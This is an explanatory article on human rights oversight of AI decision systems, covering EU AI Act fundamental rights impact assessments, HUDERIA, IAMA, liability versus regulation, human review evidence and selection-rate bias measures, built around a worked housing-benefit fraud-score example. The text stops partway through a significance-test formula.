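# Human rights checks on AI systems before and after use: discrimination assessments, explainability reviews and algorithm audits

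## What human rights oversight of AI is, and why it checks both before and after use

Human rights oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means examining AI systems for harm they could do, or have already done, to people's legal rights. It covers software that governments and companies use to make or guide decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a disability pension. Ex-ante checks take place before an organisation starts using a system, and ex-post checks take place while it is running or after it has caused harm. European data protection law already requires some checks of each kind. The EU AI Act, which takes effect in stages, adds more, and some lawyers and campaigners want stricter checks still.

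A benefits agency with far more claimants than investigators might buy software, trained on past investigations, that gives every claimant a fraud risk score. Investigators open the files with the highest scores, and the agency may stop payments while they investigate. Where fraud is rare, many of the people they investigate will have done nothing wrong.

The score affects at least four rights. If it picks out single mothers or people of foreign descent more often than others without good reason, it breaches their right to equality. It uses personal data that claimants may have provided for another purpose, which engages their right to privacy. An honest claimant whose payments stop loses, for a time, the social security that pays the rent. A person who never learns that a score led to the investigation can hardly contest it, which puts the right to an effective remedy at stake. *Licensing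 high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) cites a 2022 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice warned that when nobody can understand why a program produced a match, the person it matched may lose the chance of a real hearing in court. The best-known case of such harm is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

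Before the agency starts using the score, an impact assessment should establish whose rights it could harm, how badly, and whether the agency needs a score at all. Analysts can then compare how often the score selects people of each ethnic origin and how often it selects them wrongly. If they find a gap, lawyers have to decide whether it amounts to discrimination or the agency can justify it. An explainability review tests whether investigators and claimants can get an accurate and usable explanation of why a particular file was selected. An auditor tests the whole arrangement against stated criteria and reports the result. Once the score is in use, the agency has to monitor what happens to claimants, and someone with the power to restore payments has to hear complaints.

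### The basic terms

The software company in this example is the provider because it develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. An agency that built its own score would be both provider and deployer. Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it has a listed use, such as hiring or welfare, or is used in certain regulated products. High-risk systems are subject to the Act's stricter duties.

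A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability. A proxy is a variable that carries information about such a trait. Postcodes are the standard example. In many cities they reveal a good deal about ethnic origin, so deleting the ethnicity column from a dataset does not make a score independent of ethnicity.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when the software adds ten points to the score of anyone from a certain ethnic group. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. If the software adds ten points for irregular working hours, and far more women than men work such hours, the rule may be indirectly discriminatory even though it doesn't refer to sex. The related US doctrine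 is called disparate impact.

### How a rights check differs from risk management

In ordinary risk management, an organisation lists what could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and cost of each event, and spends money reducing the worst risks until it can accept the rest. Suppose the fraud score saves 5 million euros a year and wrongly stops the payments of 300 families, who lose 2,000 euros each. The losses come to 600,000 euros, so by a simple tally the score is well worth using.

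A rights check starts with one of the 300 families. The public savings still count, but being larger than the family's loss is not enough to justify the harm. *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna, 2019) describes the reasoning that courts apply under the European Convention on Human Rights. Many Convention rights can be restricted, but only if the law provides for the restriction and it serves one of a short list of purposes and goes no further than that purpose requires. Under this test, the 5 million euros do not justify the agency's present design if investigators could find as much fraud with fewer variables, or could keep paying people until an investigation ended.

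This test produces no number, and two competent assessors may reach different answers. Yeung and colleagues reply that decades of judgments give developers more guidance than voluntary codes of AI ethics, most of which don't explain what to do when two principles conflict. That is a fair point, but case law about policing and the press will leave many questions about a fraud score unanswered.

There is also a risk that a rights check will only lead to fixes. The legal scholar Kaminski argues in *The Developing Law of AI* that risk regulation tends to try to improve a technology when the prior question is whether anyone should use it at all. A rights check avoids this criticism only if one possible result is that the system is not deployed.

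Practice lags behind the theory. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in five EU countries. Many did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. Providers generally knew about privacy, data protection and discrimination but often did not consider other rights. For example, companies selling tools that assess children's reading often had not considered the right to education. A fraud-score vendor that took the same approach would test for bias but not consider the effects on a household left without income for three months.

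### Where the idea comes from

Equality law is the oldest source of this oversight. It works mostly after the event, when somebody who has suffered a disadvantage complains and a court or tribunal decides the case.

Data protection law introduced checks before use, and these were at first stricter than they are now. The EU directive that preceded the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let member states require prior approval for risky data processing. Malgieri and Pasquale cite Italy, where organisations needed the data protection authority's authorisation to process sensitive data, and France, where a similar rule covered some automated decisions about people's social and economic circumstances. The GDPR has no such general requirement. For high-risk processing, it relies on data protection impact assessments, in which organisations themselves examine whether their processing is necessary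 and proportionate and how to limit its effects on people's rights. Europe had moved from permission towards self-assessment before the current debate about AI began. FRA holds that self-assessment works only when it is supported by independent, well-funded bodies with expertise in rights.

Human rights treaties bind states, but companies make much of the software used in AI systems. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address this gap by setting out a responsibility for companies to respect human rights whatever their government does. Companies should meet it through due diligence, which means finding out what harm they may cause, preventing it and accounting for what they did.

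In May 2018 Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now applied this body of law to machine learning in the Toronto Declaration (*Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*). The declaration has no legal force of its own, but it sets out existing duties in some detail. Its definition of discrimination, taken from international law, covers measures with a discriminatory "purpose or effect", so a system can be discriminatory even if its provider did not intend it to be. Under the declaration, states should investigate systems before developing or buying them, again before use, and throughout their working life. Companies should submit systems with a significant risk of abuses to independent audit, and should not deploy a system if the risk is too high or they cannot reduce it.

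Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna turned such duties into a proposal for regulation with four principles. Developers must consult the people a high-risk system would affect, and redesign it if the danger is too great. They must test the system against human rights standards throughout its life. An independent regulator that can investigate and impose sanctions must oversee the developers. Developers must also keep design records, test reports and operating logs so that an outsider can later reconstruct what happened.

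The model for this is the "safety case" in offshore oil drilling, where the operator has to convince a regulator that it has found and controlled the hazards. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that critics of the safety case worry about confirmation bias, among other things, because a company that sets out to prove its system acceptable tends to find that it is. They also concede that software engineering has no tradition of designing for human rights, which means much of the method still has to be invented.

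### When regulation beforehand beats liability afterwards

Instead of paying for examinations before use, a society could let organisations deploy what they like and make them compensate the people they harm. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School gave the standard economic analysis of this choice in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argues that the answer depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape being sued, and what each method costs to administer.

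Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the argument in mathematical form. A party spends an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when the party minimises

*x + p(x) · h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a party that faces only liability minimises

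*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*,

where *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is everything the party owns. If victims often fail to sue, or if the harm exceeds the party's assets, the second term shrinks and the party spends too little on care.

Suppose a faulty fraud score costs 10,000 people 1,000 euros each, a total of 10 million euros. Victims recover only 1% of their losses, because most do not know about the score and a lawsuit would cost more than they lost. The provider's expected liability is therefore 100,000 euros. Testing before launch would have cost 500,000 euros and prevented all of the harm, for a net gain to society of 9.5 million euros. But a provider that looks only at its own accounts would not buy the testing, because it would cost 400,000 euros more than it saved in liability. Liability alone would make the testing worthwhile for the provider only if victims recovered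 more than 5% of their losses.

In principle, higher damages could close the gap. Shavell (2008) shows in *Liability for accidents* that if a party pays for harm *h* with probability *q*, damages should rise to *h/q*. If *q* is 1%, a claimant who lost 1,000 euros would collect 100,000. Courts that award compensation only for actual loss cannot do this. A rule that requires testing before use avoids this problem because it does not depend on anybody suing, but it works only if the regulator knows which tests to require.

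Knowledge is the weak point of regulation in Shavell's analysis. He assumes that parties know their own risks and that the regulator knows only the average, so it must set one standard for everybody. Low-risk parties then spend too much on care and high-risk parties too little. In his numerical example the harm from an accident varies between 10,000 and 100,000 dollars from party to party, and the best uniform standard, with regulation alone, is 86.12 dollars of care each. Whether liability does better depends on how far the threat of paying has weakened:

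| Party's assets | Chance of being sued | Better method, if only one is used | Best required standard when both are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70.00 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76.00 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, combining regulation and liability works better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower minimum because the fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous parties to exceed it. In the last row, liability is too weak to change anyone's behaviour, so regulation alone works just as well.

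Of the four factors, the chance of escaping suit strongly favours regulating the fraud score, because the harm is spread thinly over many people who cannot trace it to its source. Shavell gives both as reasons to expect few lawsuits. Ability to pay matters less for a public agency, though it may matter for a small provider. Administrative cost favours liability, which costs nothing until harm occurs, whereas a regulator must examine harmless systems too. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell reports estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Knowledge would normally favour liability as well, on the assumption that providers understand the risks they create, but FRA's interviews undercut that assumption. In an extension of the 1983 model, parties who underestimate a danger take even less care, which strengthens the case for regulation.

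The model is limited here because it assumes that parties minimise their costs, which fits a software company better than a government department, and because it measures all harm in money. Anyone who thinks that no payment can make up for being accused of fraud on ethnic grounds has a further reason to prefer prevention, beyond Shavell's argument.

### Justification before use, and the case against it

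Malgieri and Pasquale would go beyond compulsory testing and require a licence for high-risk systems. A system would be unlawful until its provider had satisfied a public authority that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. A company would therefore have to prove in advance that its fraud score, for example, was lawful, whereas at present the claimant or an underfunded regulator has to prove that it breaks the law.

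By proof they mean a justification, which they distinguish from an explanation. An explanation describes how a result came about, for example, that the claimant's score was high because of three changes of address in a year. A justification measures that result against a norm. The company would have to show that changes of address predict fraud, that the agency may lawfully use them, and that using them is fair to people who move often because they are poor. At least a summary of the justification should be public so that people can use it to contest decisions.

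Malgieri and Pasquale argue against waiting until AI systems are in use to check them, partly for the familiar reasons that litigation takes years and large companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. They also make a less familiar argument, that people come to depend on these systems. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika and then against ChatGPT, and some people who had come to rely on them suffered distress. By then, they argue, the authority risked harming users whether it allowed the systems or blocked them. An agency that had replaced half its investigators with a scoring system would face a similar problem. The Italian cases show that late intervention can harm users, but they are weaker evidence for licensing, because nobody knows whether an examiner would have foreseen the harm.

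They cite precedents from finance and medicine. American law forbids lenders to use race, sex or marital status in credit scoring, and fees from drug companies help fund the agency that approves their products. They suggest that licensing could begin with the largest companies and the most troubling uses, for example with requirements for systems that affect more than a million people. They recognise that a small firm can also build a dangerous system, and a fraud-scoring system in a medium-sized city would fall below that threshold. They leave estimating the licensing authority's cost to later work.

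Opponents of licensing object first to the delay, which harms people if the new system is better than what it replaces. The Toronto Declaration itself acknowledges that machine learning could improve diagnosis and widen access to healthcare. If investigators now choose files on a hunch, a well-tested score might be fairer, and they would have to keep relying on hunches during the review. This is a serious argument for quick and proportionate checks, but a weaker one for relying on liability, because critics of AI regulation make the same complaint about lawsuits. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) reports an opponent's view that differing liability rules in the American states would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers.

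The second objection, that some harms do not exist until people use the system, is harder to answer. Suppose the score starts with a slight bias against one neighbourhood. Investigators go there more often and so find more fraud there, while missing fraud elsewhere. The provider retrains the software on the new cases, and the bias grows. A test before launch would have found only the original bias, perhaps too small to matter. The way people use the score can change as well. An investigator who treats it as a hint at first may treat it as a verdict a year later, and FRA warns that human overseers can rely too heavily on a system's output or miss its mistakes. Yeung and colleagues, who favour examination before use, accept that deployed systems invariably show effects that are hard to anticipate and may spread fast.

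Most regimes therefore combine checks before and after use. The GDPR pairs impact assessments with a right to contest certain automated decisions, and the AI Act pairs duties before a system reaches the market with supervision afterwards. Yeung and colleagues add "AI vigilance", a duty to record harmful incidents and reassess the system in response. Writers on the most advanced AI models tend to rank regulation beforehand above liability afterwards. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers liability inadequate and calls for regulation beforehand, while an essay in Lawfare gives liability an "important, albeit subsidiary" role.

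Shavell's model supports only part of this. When the chance of compensation is 1%, the threat of lawsuits is so weak that adding liability to regulation would probably achieve very little. The better reasons for checking after deployment lie outside the model. Through monitoring, regulators can learn things that nobody could have known at launch, which reduces the ignorance that makes regulation clumsy. People whose rights a system has violated are also entitled to a remedy, whether or not their claims deter anyone.

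Checks before use also make later checks possible. If an agency records before launch how often it expects the score to select each group, it can see six months later whether the actual rates differ. Without that record, a claimant who suspects discrimination has nothing to compare the actual rates with.

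## The fundamental rights impact assessment, step by step

The impact assessment is the natural place for such a record. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out one kind, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Governments and human rights bodies have written their own methods, several of which are more demanding than the Act.

Suppose a city's housing benefit office pays 40,000 households an average of 150 euros a week each and wants to buy software that scores every household's fraud risk each month. Over a year, the office would investigate the 2,000 households with the highest scores and stop each household's payments until its investigation ended, which takes eight weeks on average. When the provider tested the software on old cases, 400 of the 2,000 households it flagged had committed fraud and 1,600 had not.

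### Who has to carry one out

The duty in Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. It covers the high-risk uses that the Act lists, except critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply.

Most private employers therefore do not have to carry out the assessment. A city council that uses a high-risk AI system to rank job applicants must assess the effect on their rights, but a supermarket chain using the same software does not have to. Being wrongly rejected by the software harms an applicant to the supermarket no less, so it is hard to justify this distinction by the size of the harm.

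Providers have a separate duty to manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, whoever their customers are, which gives the supermarket's applicants some protection. But as FRA points out, providers have limited knowledge of how a particular customer will use a system. The company selling the fraud score may not know that this office stops payments during an investigation, which is the most dangerous part of the plan.

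The housing office is a public body, so it has to carry out an assessment if its score counts as high-risk. It might argue that the score is only preparatory because a person reads each file. Some of the people FRA interviewed about the same system disagreed over how to classify it.

### What the Act asks for

The assessment has six required parts. The housing office's first draft might look like this:

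| Required content | The office's draft answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Monthly scoring of all households; investigators open the files with the highest scores |
| Period and frequency of use | Every month for two years |
| People and groups likely to feel the effects | Tenants on housing benefit, especially single parents, people with irregular earnings and recent migrants |
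| Specific risks of harm to them | Rent arrears, eviction, false accusation, selection through proxies for ethnic origin |
| How human oversight will work | An investigator reads every file before making a finding |
| What it will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A named manager can restore payments; a complaints desk answers within ten days |

An office could fill in all six rows conscientiously and still go ahead with a bad system. The list does not require it to show that it needs the score, and sets no level of risk at which it has to stop. The last row covers what happens after harm has occurred. FRA concedes that the article does not explicitly mention measures to reduce risk beforehand, but treats them as an essential part of the assessment. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds public bodies when they apply EU law and has its own test of necessity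 and proportionality, but a tenant would usually have to rely on that test in court, after the payments had stopped.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This means a second city doesn't have to repeat the first city's work, but it also lets an office adopt a general assessment that the provider wrote without any particular tenants in mind. If the deployer considers that any of the six elements has changed, it must update the information.

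After completing the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results on a standard form. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to enforce the Act, has to write this form, which so far exists only as a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is looking for deployers to try the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version when the duty starts to apply in December 2027. The draft follows the six required parts of the assessment, so how much it adds will depend largely on whether its questions go beyond them.

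### Borrowing from the data protection assessment

The housing office will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment as well, because it is profiling people on a large scale. Under the AI Act as first adopted, the fundamental rights assessment was to "complement" the data protection assessment where that assessment already met one of the duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that wording in July 2026. Deployers may now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment, so the office need not describe its data, purposes and security twice. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the two assessments in one 64-page document.

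The saving carries a risk. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) sets out a method for researchers who apply for EU money. The Commission's research department published this note as advice, not as official guidance. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Mantelero argues in the note that people who assess other rights through a data protection assessment end up justifying their decision in data protection terms, which hides their reasoning about everything else.

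This could happen in the housing office. Its data protection officer could show that the office has a legal basis for the score, collects only the data it needs and stores it securely, and a family could still lose its flat. The amendment does not excuse the omission, since the office may cross-refer only where the earlier document already meets the requirement. But someone short of time will find it easier to copy a section on risks to individuals than to check whether it covers eviction.

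### Finding the rights at stake

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a fuller method, called HUDERIA. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 to assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is non-binding. Assessors begin with a context-based risk analysis. They then engage with the people concerned, assess the risks and impacts in detail, and write a mitigation plan. They repeat the review while the system is in use, because the system and its surroundings can change.

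In the context-based analysis, assessors look for risk factors in the setting where an organisation would use the system, in how the provider built it, and in how the organisation would deploy it. The housing office's tenants have few savings. The provider trained the score on past investigations, and investigators had spent most of their time in three neighbourhoods. The office plans to stop payments before anyone has proved anything. The team uses such facts to draw up a first list of rights and decide how thorough the rest of the assessment needs to be. A system with trivial effects might need little further assessment.

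Current practice is weakest at this step. FRA held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025, and found that none of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. A provider in education came closest, with a structured method for analysing risks that it tried to align with the GDPR and the AI Act. Of the eight respondents from providers and deployers in public benefits, five raised bias and five raised privacy or data protection. None named the right to social security and social assistance, although one mentioned that people could lose income. In law enforcement, nobody mentioned the presumption of innocence.

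The sample is small, and the interviewees were preparing for rules that did not yet apply, so the study cannot show how many organisations will comply. It does show that those interviewed still had much work to do. More of them knew about discrimination than in FRA's similar 2020 study, but they did not always act on that knowledge. One employer had measured its system for gender and age bias, which raised awareness but led to no new process or policy.

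FRA suggests starting every assessment with privacy and data protection, equality, and the right to an effective remedy, then adding the rights that matter in the particular field. For the housing office, these would include social security, respect for the home, and the rights of children in the household. One expert FRA interviewed works from a list of 50 rights and first asks what the system does and where, so the team can quickly drop those that do not apply. This takes more work than relying on memory, which failed the eight respondents in public benefits.

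### Asking the people affected

Under HUDERIA, assessors identify who could be affected, consider how their own position may limit what they notice, and decide what they want to learn from others before choosing how to consult them. Article 27 does not list consultation among the assessment's required contents. The Act's preamble says only that deployers could involve representatives of the people concerned, independent experts and civil society groups.

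Consultation can turn up facts that are missing from the provider's data. A debt adviser might tell the housing office that local landlords start eviction proceedings after two months of arrears. An eight-week investigation would then bring many households to about the point where they could lose their homes. A software engineer has no reason to know this, and the office's records may show only that it eventually repaid the money.

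The usual complaint is that organisations consult for show. The office could invite a tenants' group to a meeting a week before launch and change nothing. Tenants can describe what happens when their payments stop without understanding the statistical model, though they might struggle to comment on the model itself. Those with the most to lose may also be the least willing to criticise the office that pays their rent. Members of the public can raise useful questions too. One of the 18 who took part in FRA's study asked how people could complain about a system they did not know existed.

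The office can improve the consultation by holding it before signing the contract, paying people for their time, and publishing what they said along with its reasons for rejecting any of it. No procedure can make managers change their minds, but a tenants' group could then at least show that the office had ignored a warning.

### Grading the harm

HUDERIA grades each potential harm on four variables. Scale is how serious the harm would be for a person who suffers it. Scope is how many people it would reach. Reversibility is how far the organisation could put things right afterwards, and probability is how likely the harm is to happen. For the original plan, the housing office might reach these grades:

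| Right | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security and the home | Very high: no money for rent | 1,600 innocent households a year | The office can repay arrears but cannot return a lost flat | Almost certain for arrears, lower for eviction |
| Privacy | Moderate | All 40,000 households | The office can delete the scores | Certain |
| Equality | High | Unknown before testing | Hard to undo an accusation | Unknown before testing |
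| Effective remedy | High | Everyone the investigators select | The office can reopen cases | High, because its letters do not mention the score |

The first row needs attention first, even though privacy has the widest scope. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become irreversible if it waited. The same order makes sense for a public office.

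The office cannot fill in the equality row from its existing records because it holds no data on ethnic origin. Until 2026, the AI Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such sensitive data to look for bias. The European Parliament and Council then extended it to deployers, provided that the test is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The office would have to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The provision permits the test but does not require it, so an office can still choose not to run it and leave the row blank.

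People tend to turn grades into numbers. If the office scored the rights from 1 to 4, it might give social security a 4 and each of the others a 2, for an average of 2.5. Better encryption might then reduce the privacy score to 1 and the average to 2.25. The assessment would look better even though just as many families would be unable to pay the rent.

Mantelero's method avoids this. As Rijo describes it, assessors rate each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, and do not convert the ratings into numbers or average them across rights. The Catalan data protection authority has released free software that works in a similar way. It rates four risk indicators for each right affected, according to Rijo (2026) in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*.

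Canada uses a numerical score. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before using a system that makes or helps make administrative decisions about people. Their answers about the project, the data and the likely effects produce a raw impact score. Answers on matters such as consultation, data quality and procedural fairness produce a separate mitigation score. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, which cover 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75% and 76–100%.

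The level determines which safeguards apply. At levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Departments need outside peer review from level II upwards, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending.

Suppose the housing score were 56%, which is level III. Enough mitigation points would reduce it to 56% × 0.85 = 47.6%, which is level II, and the rules would no longer require a person to make the final decision. Good preparation in one area does not make human judgement unnecessary in another, though the deduction may be a fair reward for it.

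The Canadian approach still has merit. A manager who wants to avoid peer review cannot simply describe the harm as moderate, because the tool calculates the level from dozens of more specific answers. Methods that rely on judgement describe the harm better, but often leave the organisation to decide what to do about it. A score seems reasonable for deciding how closely others should examine a system, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a harm is acceptable, and a level II result from the Canadian tool should not be used that way.

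### Whether the office needs the score at all

IAMA, a method that researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021, gives most weight to this question. A team of lawyers, data specialists, managers and others first discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm, then examines the data and the algorithm itself, and then considers how staff will use the output. In the last part, the team goes through the sort of questions a court would ask. It identifies the right affected, looks for specific legislation, and judges how serious the interference is. It then asks what the algorithm is meant to achieve, whether it would succeed, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the remaining interference. The team writes down its reasoning and does not calculate a score.

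For the housing office, the answer depends on how the score compares with a simpler check, which the provider had no reason to show. The office could compare the income that tenants declare with their tax records. In the same past cases, it would have flagged 1,000 households this way, of which 350 had committed fraud. Using the score, it would catch 50 more cases of fraud, but investigators would have to open another 1,000 files, 950 of them on innocent households. That is 19 wrongful investigations for each additional case of fraud, and the score also requires far more personal data.

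People may reasonably disagree about whether 19 is too many, but they could hardly debate it without the comparison. An assessment limited to the six parts Article 27 requires would not have produced that comparison.

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is closer to the Act. It is written for public authorities that must comply with the new duty, and it divides the work into five phases. Like IAMA, it treats the assessment as a structured discussion. ECNL and the Danish Institute warn against reducing it to a checklist and insist that the result must inform decisions about deployment, "not merely justify them after the fact." They evidently don't object to forms, since the guide includes a questionnaire, but a form becomes a checklist when the organisation fills it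 in after making its decision.

Of these methods, only Canada's attaches fixed consequences to the result, and these apply only to federal departments. HUDERIA has the most developed way of describing harm, and IAMA has the clearest test of justification. A public body that must comply with the AI Act could use the ECNL guide for the overall process and the last part of IAMA for the decision.

### Human review as a safeguard

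The housing office's draft relies on investigators to catch the score's mistakes. FRA found that the organisations it studied also relied heavily on human oversight. In most cases it was unclear why they had chosen a particular safeguard or whether anyone had tested it.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Interviews afterwards suggested that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

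In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people recruited online to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. The participants did worse than the score alone and could not judge how accurate it was. The score also influenced them differently by race, raising their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lowering them for white defendants. The participants were not trained judges, so the study is weaker evidence about courts than it is against the belief that anyone can supervise a score.

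Reviewers do not always defer to algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found no evidence that people trusted an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The third, with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find that pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is encouraging, but an office without a recent scandal cannot assume that its staff will be as alert.

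The best evidence for human review comes from people doing their actual jobs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault meant that staff at a child protection hotline saw some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with information from the call and from their records.

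These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish an error in a single case from a bias across many. An investigator with a tenant's payslips can see when that tenant's score is wrong. But if the score selects single mothers twice as often as other tenants with similar finances, each high score may look plausible, and only someone who examines the totals will notice the pattern.

The office should therefore have investigators record their own view of a file before they see the score, and have someone else check the totals. It can also test its reviewers by inserting files with scores it knows to be wrong. FRA's interviewees mentioned deliberately flagging more false positives so that staff would not get used to agreeing with the system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) proposes that agencies be required to show evidence that human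 oversight works before they rely on it. The housing office has no such evidence yet, so it should not lower any risk grade merely because a person will read the file.

### Using, changing or abandoning the score

HUDERIA's mitigation plan ranks four responses to harm in order of preference: avoiding it, reducing it, restoring what people have lost, and compensating them for any harm that remains. The office's first draft started near the end of this list, with a manager who could restore payments and a desk that would answer complaints.

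In the revised plan, the office selects files with the income match and uses the score only to decide which of those 1,000 files to open first. The number of innocent households under investigation falls from 1,600 to 650. Payments continue during an investigation unless an investigator has evidence of fraud in that case and a senior official agrees to stop them. Paying the 350 fraudulent households for eight more weeks will cost the office up to 420,000 euros a year, and it may not recover all of it. The office accepts this cost because the alternative is to withhold rent from 650 households that have done nothing wrong.

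The office then grades the harms again. Arrears, which were almost certain, are now unlikely. Scoring 1,000 households instead of 40,000 reduces the effect on privacy but does not eliminate it. Tenants now learn by letter that a score affected the order of the files and how to complain. The score might still put people of one ethnic origin at the front of the queue, so the office decides to test for this before launch and to abandon the score if it finds a difference that it cannot justify and the provider cannot remove. The office would lose little by abandoning the score, since the income match works without it.

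A real office may not be this hard on its own project, because by the time of the assessment managers have usually promised savings, and the assessor may report to them. In one case in FRA's study, the deployer of a system that predicts prisoners' behaviour said two audits had found no bias in it, but an outside expert said it appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. In another, according to one expert, the deployer of a system for spotting false complaints to the police had carried out no assessment because it believed the system processed no personal data. Another expert disagreed. FRA did not establish who was right in either case, and a self-assessment could not have done so.

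The argument for self-assessment is that an outsider could not do the work alone. Only the office knows how it handles a file, and no authority has the staff to write an assessment for every benefits office in Europe. A written self-assessment also gives outsiders something to examine. When equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights need documents required by the AI Act for their work, they can demand them. In some situations, they can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. But the authority that receives the housing office's form does not have to approve it, and the office does not have to wait for an answer. Under the licensing scheme that Malgieri and Pasquale propose, the score would be unlawful until it was approved.

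The public will see less of the assessment than the authority does. Public bodies have to enter a summary of its findings in an EU database that anyone can consult. This does not apply to systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control, where people often have the least power to object. Banks and insurers do not have to register their use. Canadian departments, by contrast, have to publish their completed assessments.

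An office has reason to withhold the exact variables and their weights if it fears that fraudsters will exploit them or if the provider wants to protect its trade secrets. Neither concern justifies withholding the list of groups at risk, the expected number of wrongful investigations or the promise to keep paying rent. A tenants' group could use this information to compare the plan with what its members experience.

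The office must also keep the document up to date, although Article 27 largely leaves it to the office to judge when something has changed. It would do better to set the triggers for an update in advance, such as a new version of the score, a rise in complaints or a shortage of investigators. A shortage matters because if the office could no longer open all 1,000 files, the score would again determine who is investigated.

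## Measuring whether a system treats groups differently

The housing office has promised to test whether its score puts people of one ethnic origin at the front of the queue. Analysts need to know each household's group and how the score ranked it. For most measures, they also need to know the outcome the score was meant to predict, in this case whether the household had committed fraud. The simplest measure, the selection rate, requires only the group and the decision. Regulators have used it longest in hiring.

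### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of its members whom a system selects, divided by the number it considers. Suppose an employer's software screens 1,000 job applicants. It selects 180 of the 600 in group A, a rate of 30%, and 84 of the 400 in group B, a rate of 21%. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the highest:

*impact ratio = 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70*

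Under a rule of thumb in American guidelines from 1978, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of "adverse impact" and generally do not regard a higher ratio that way. This employer would have needed to select 12 more people from group B to reach 0.80.

A smaller employer using the same software selects 18 of 60 applicants from group A and 8 of 40 from group B. Its impact ratio of 0.67 looks slightly worse, but two more selections from group B would have raised it to 0.83, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

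A significance test estimates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least this large if both groups really had the same chance. If *a* and *b* are the two selection rates, *n* and *m* the numbers of applicants, and *r* the selection rate for everyone together, then

*z = (a − b) ÷ √( r(1 − r)(1/n + 1/m) )*

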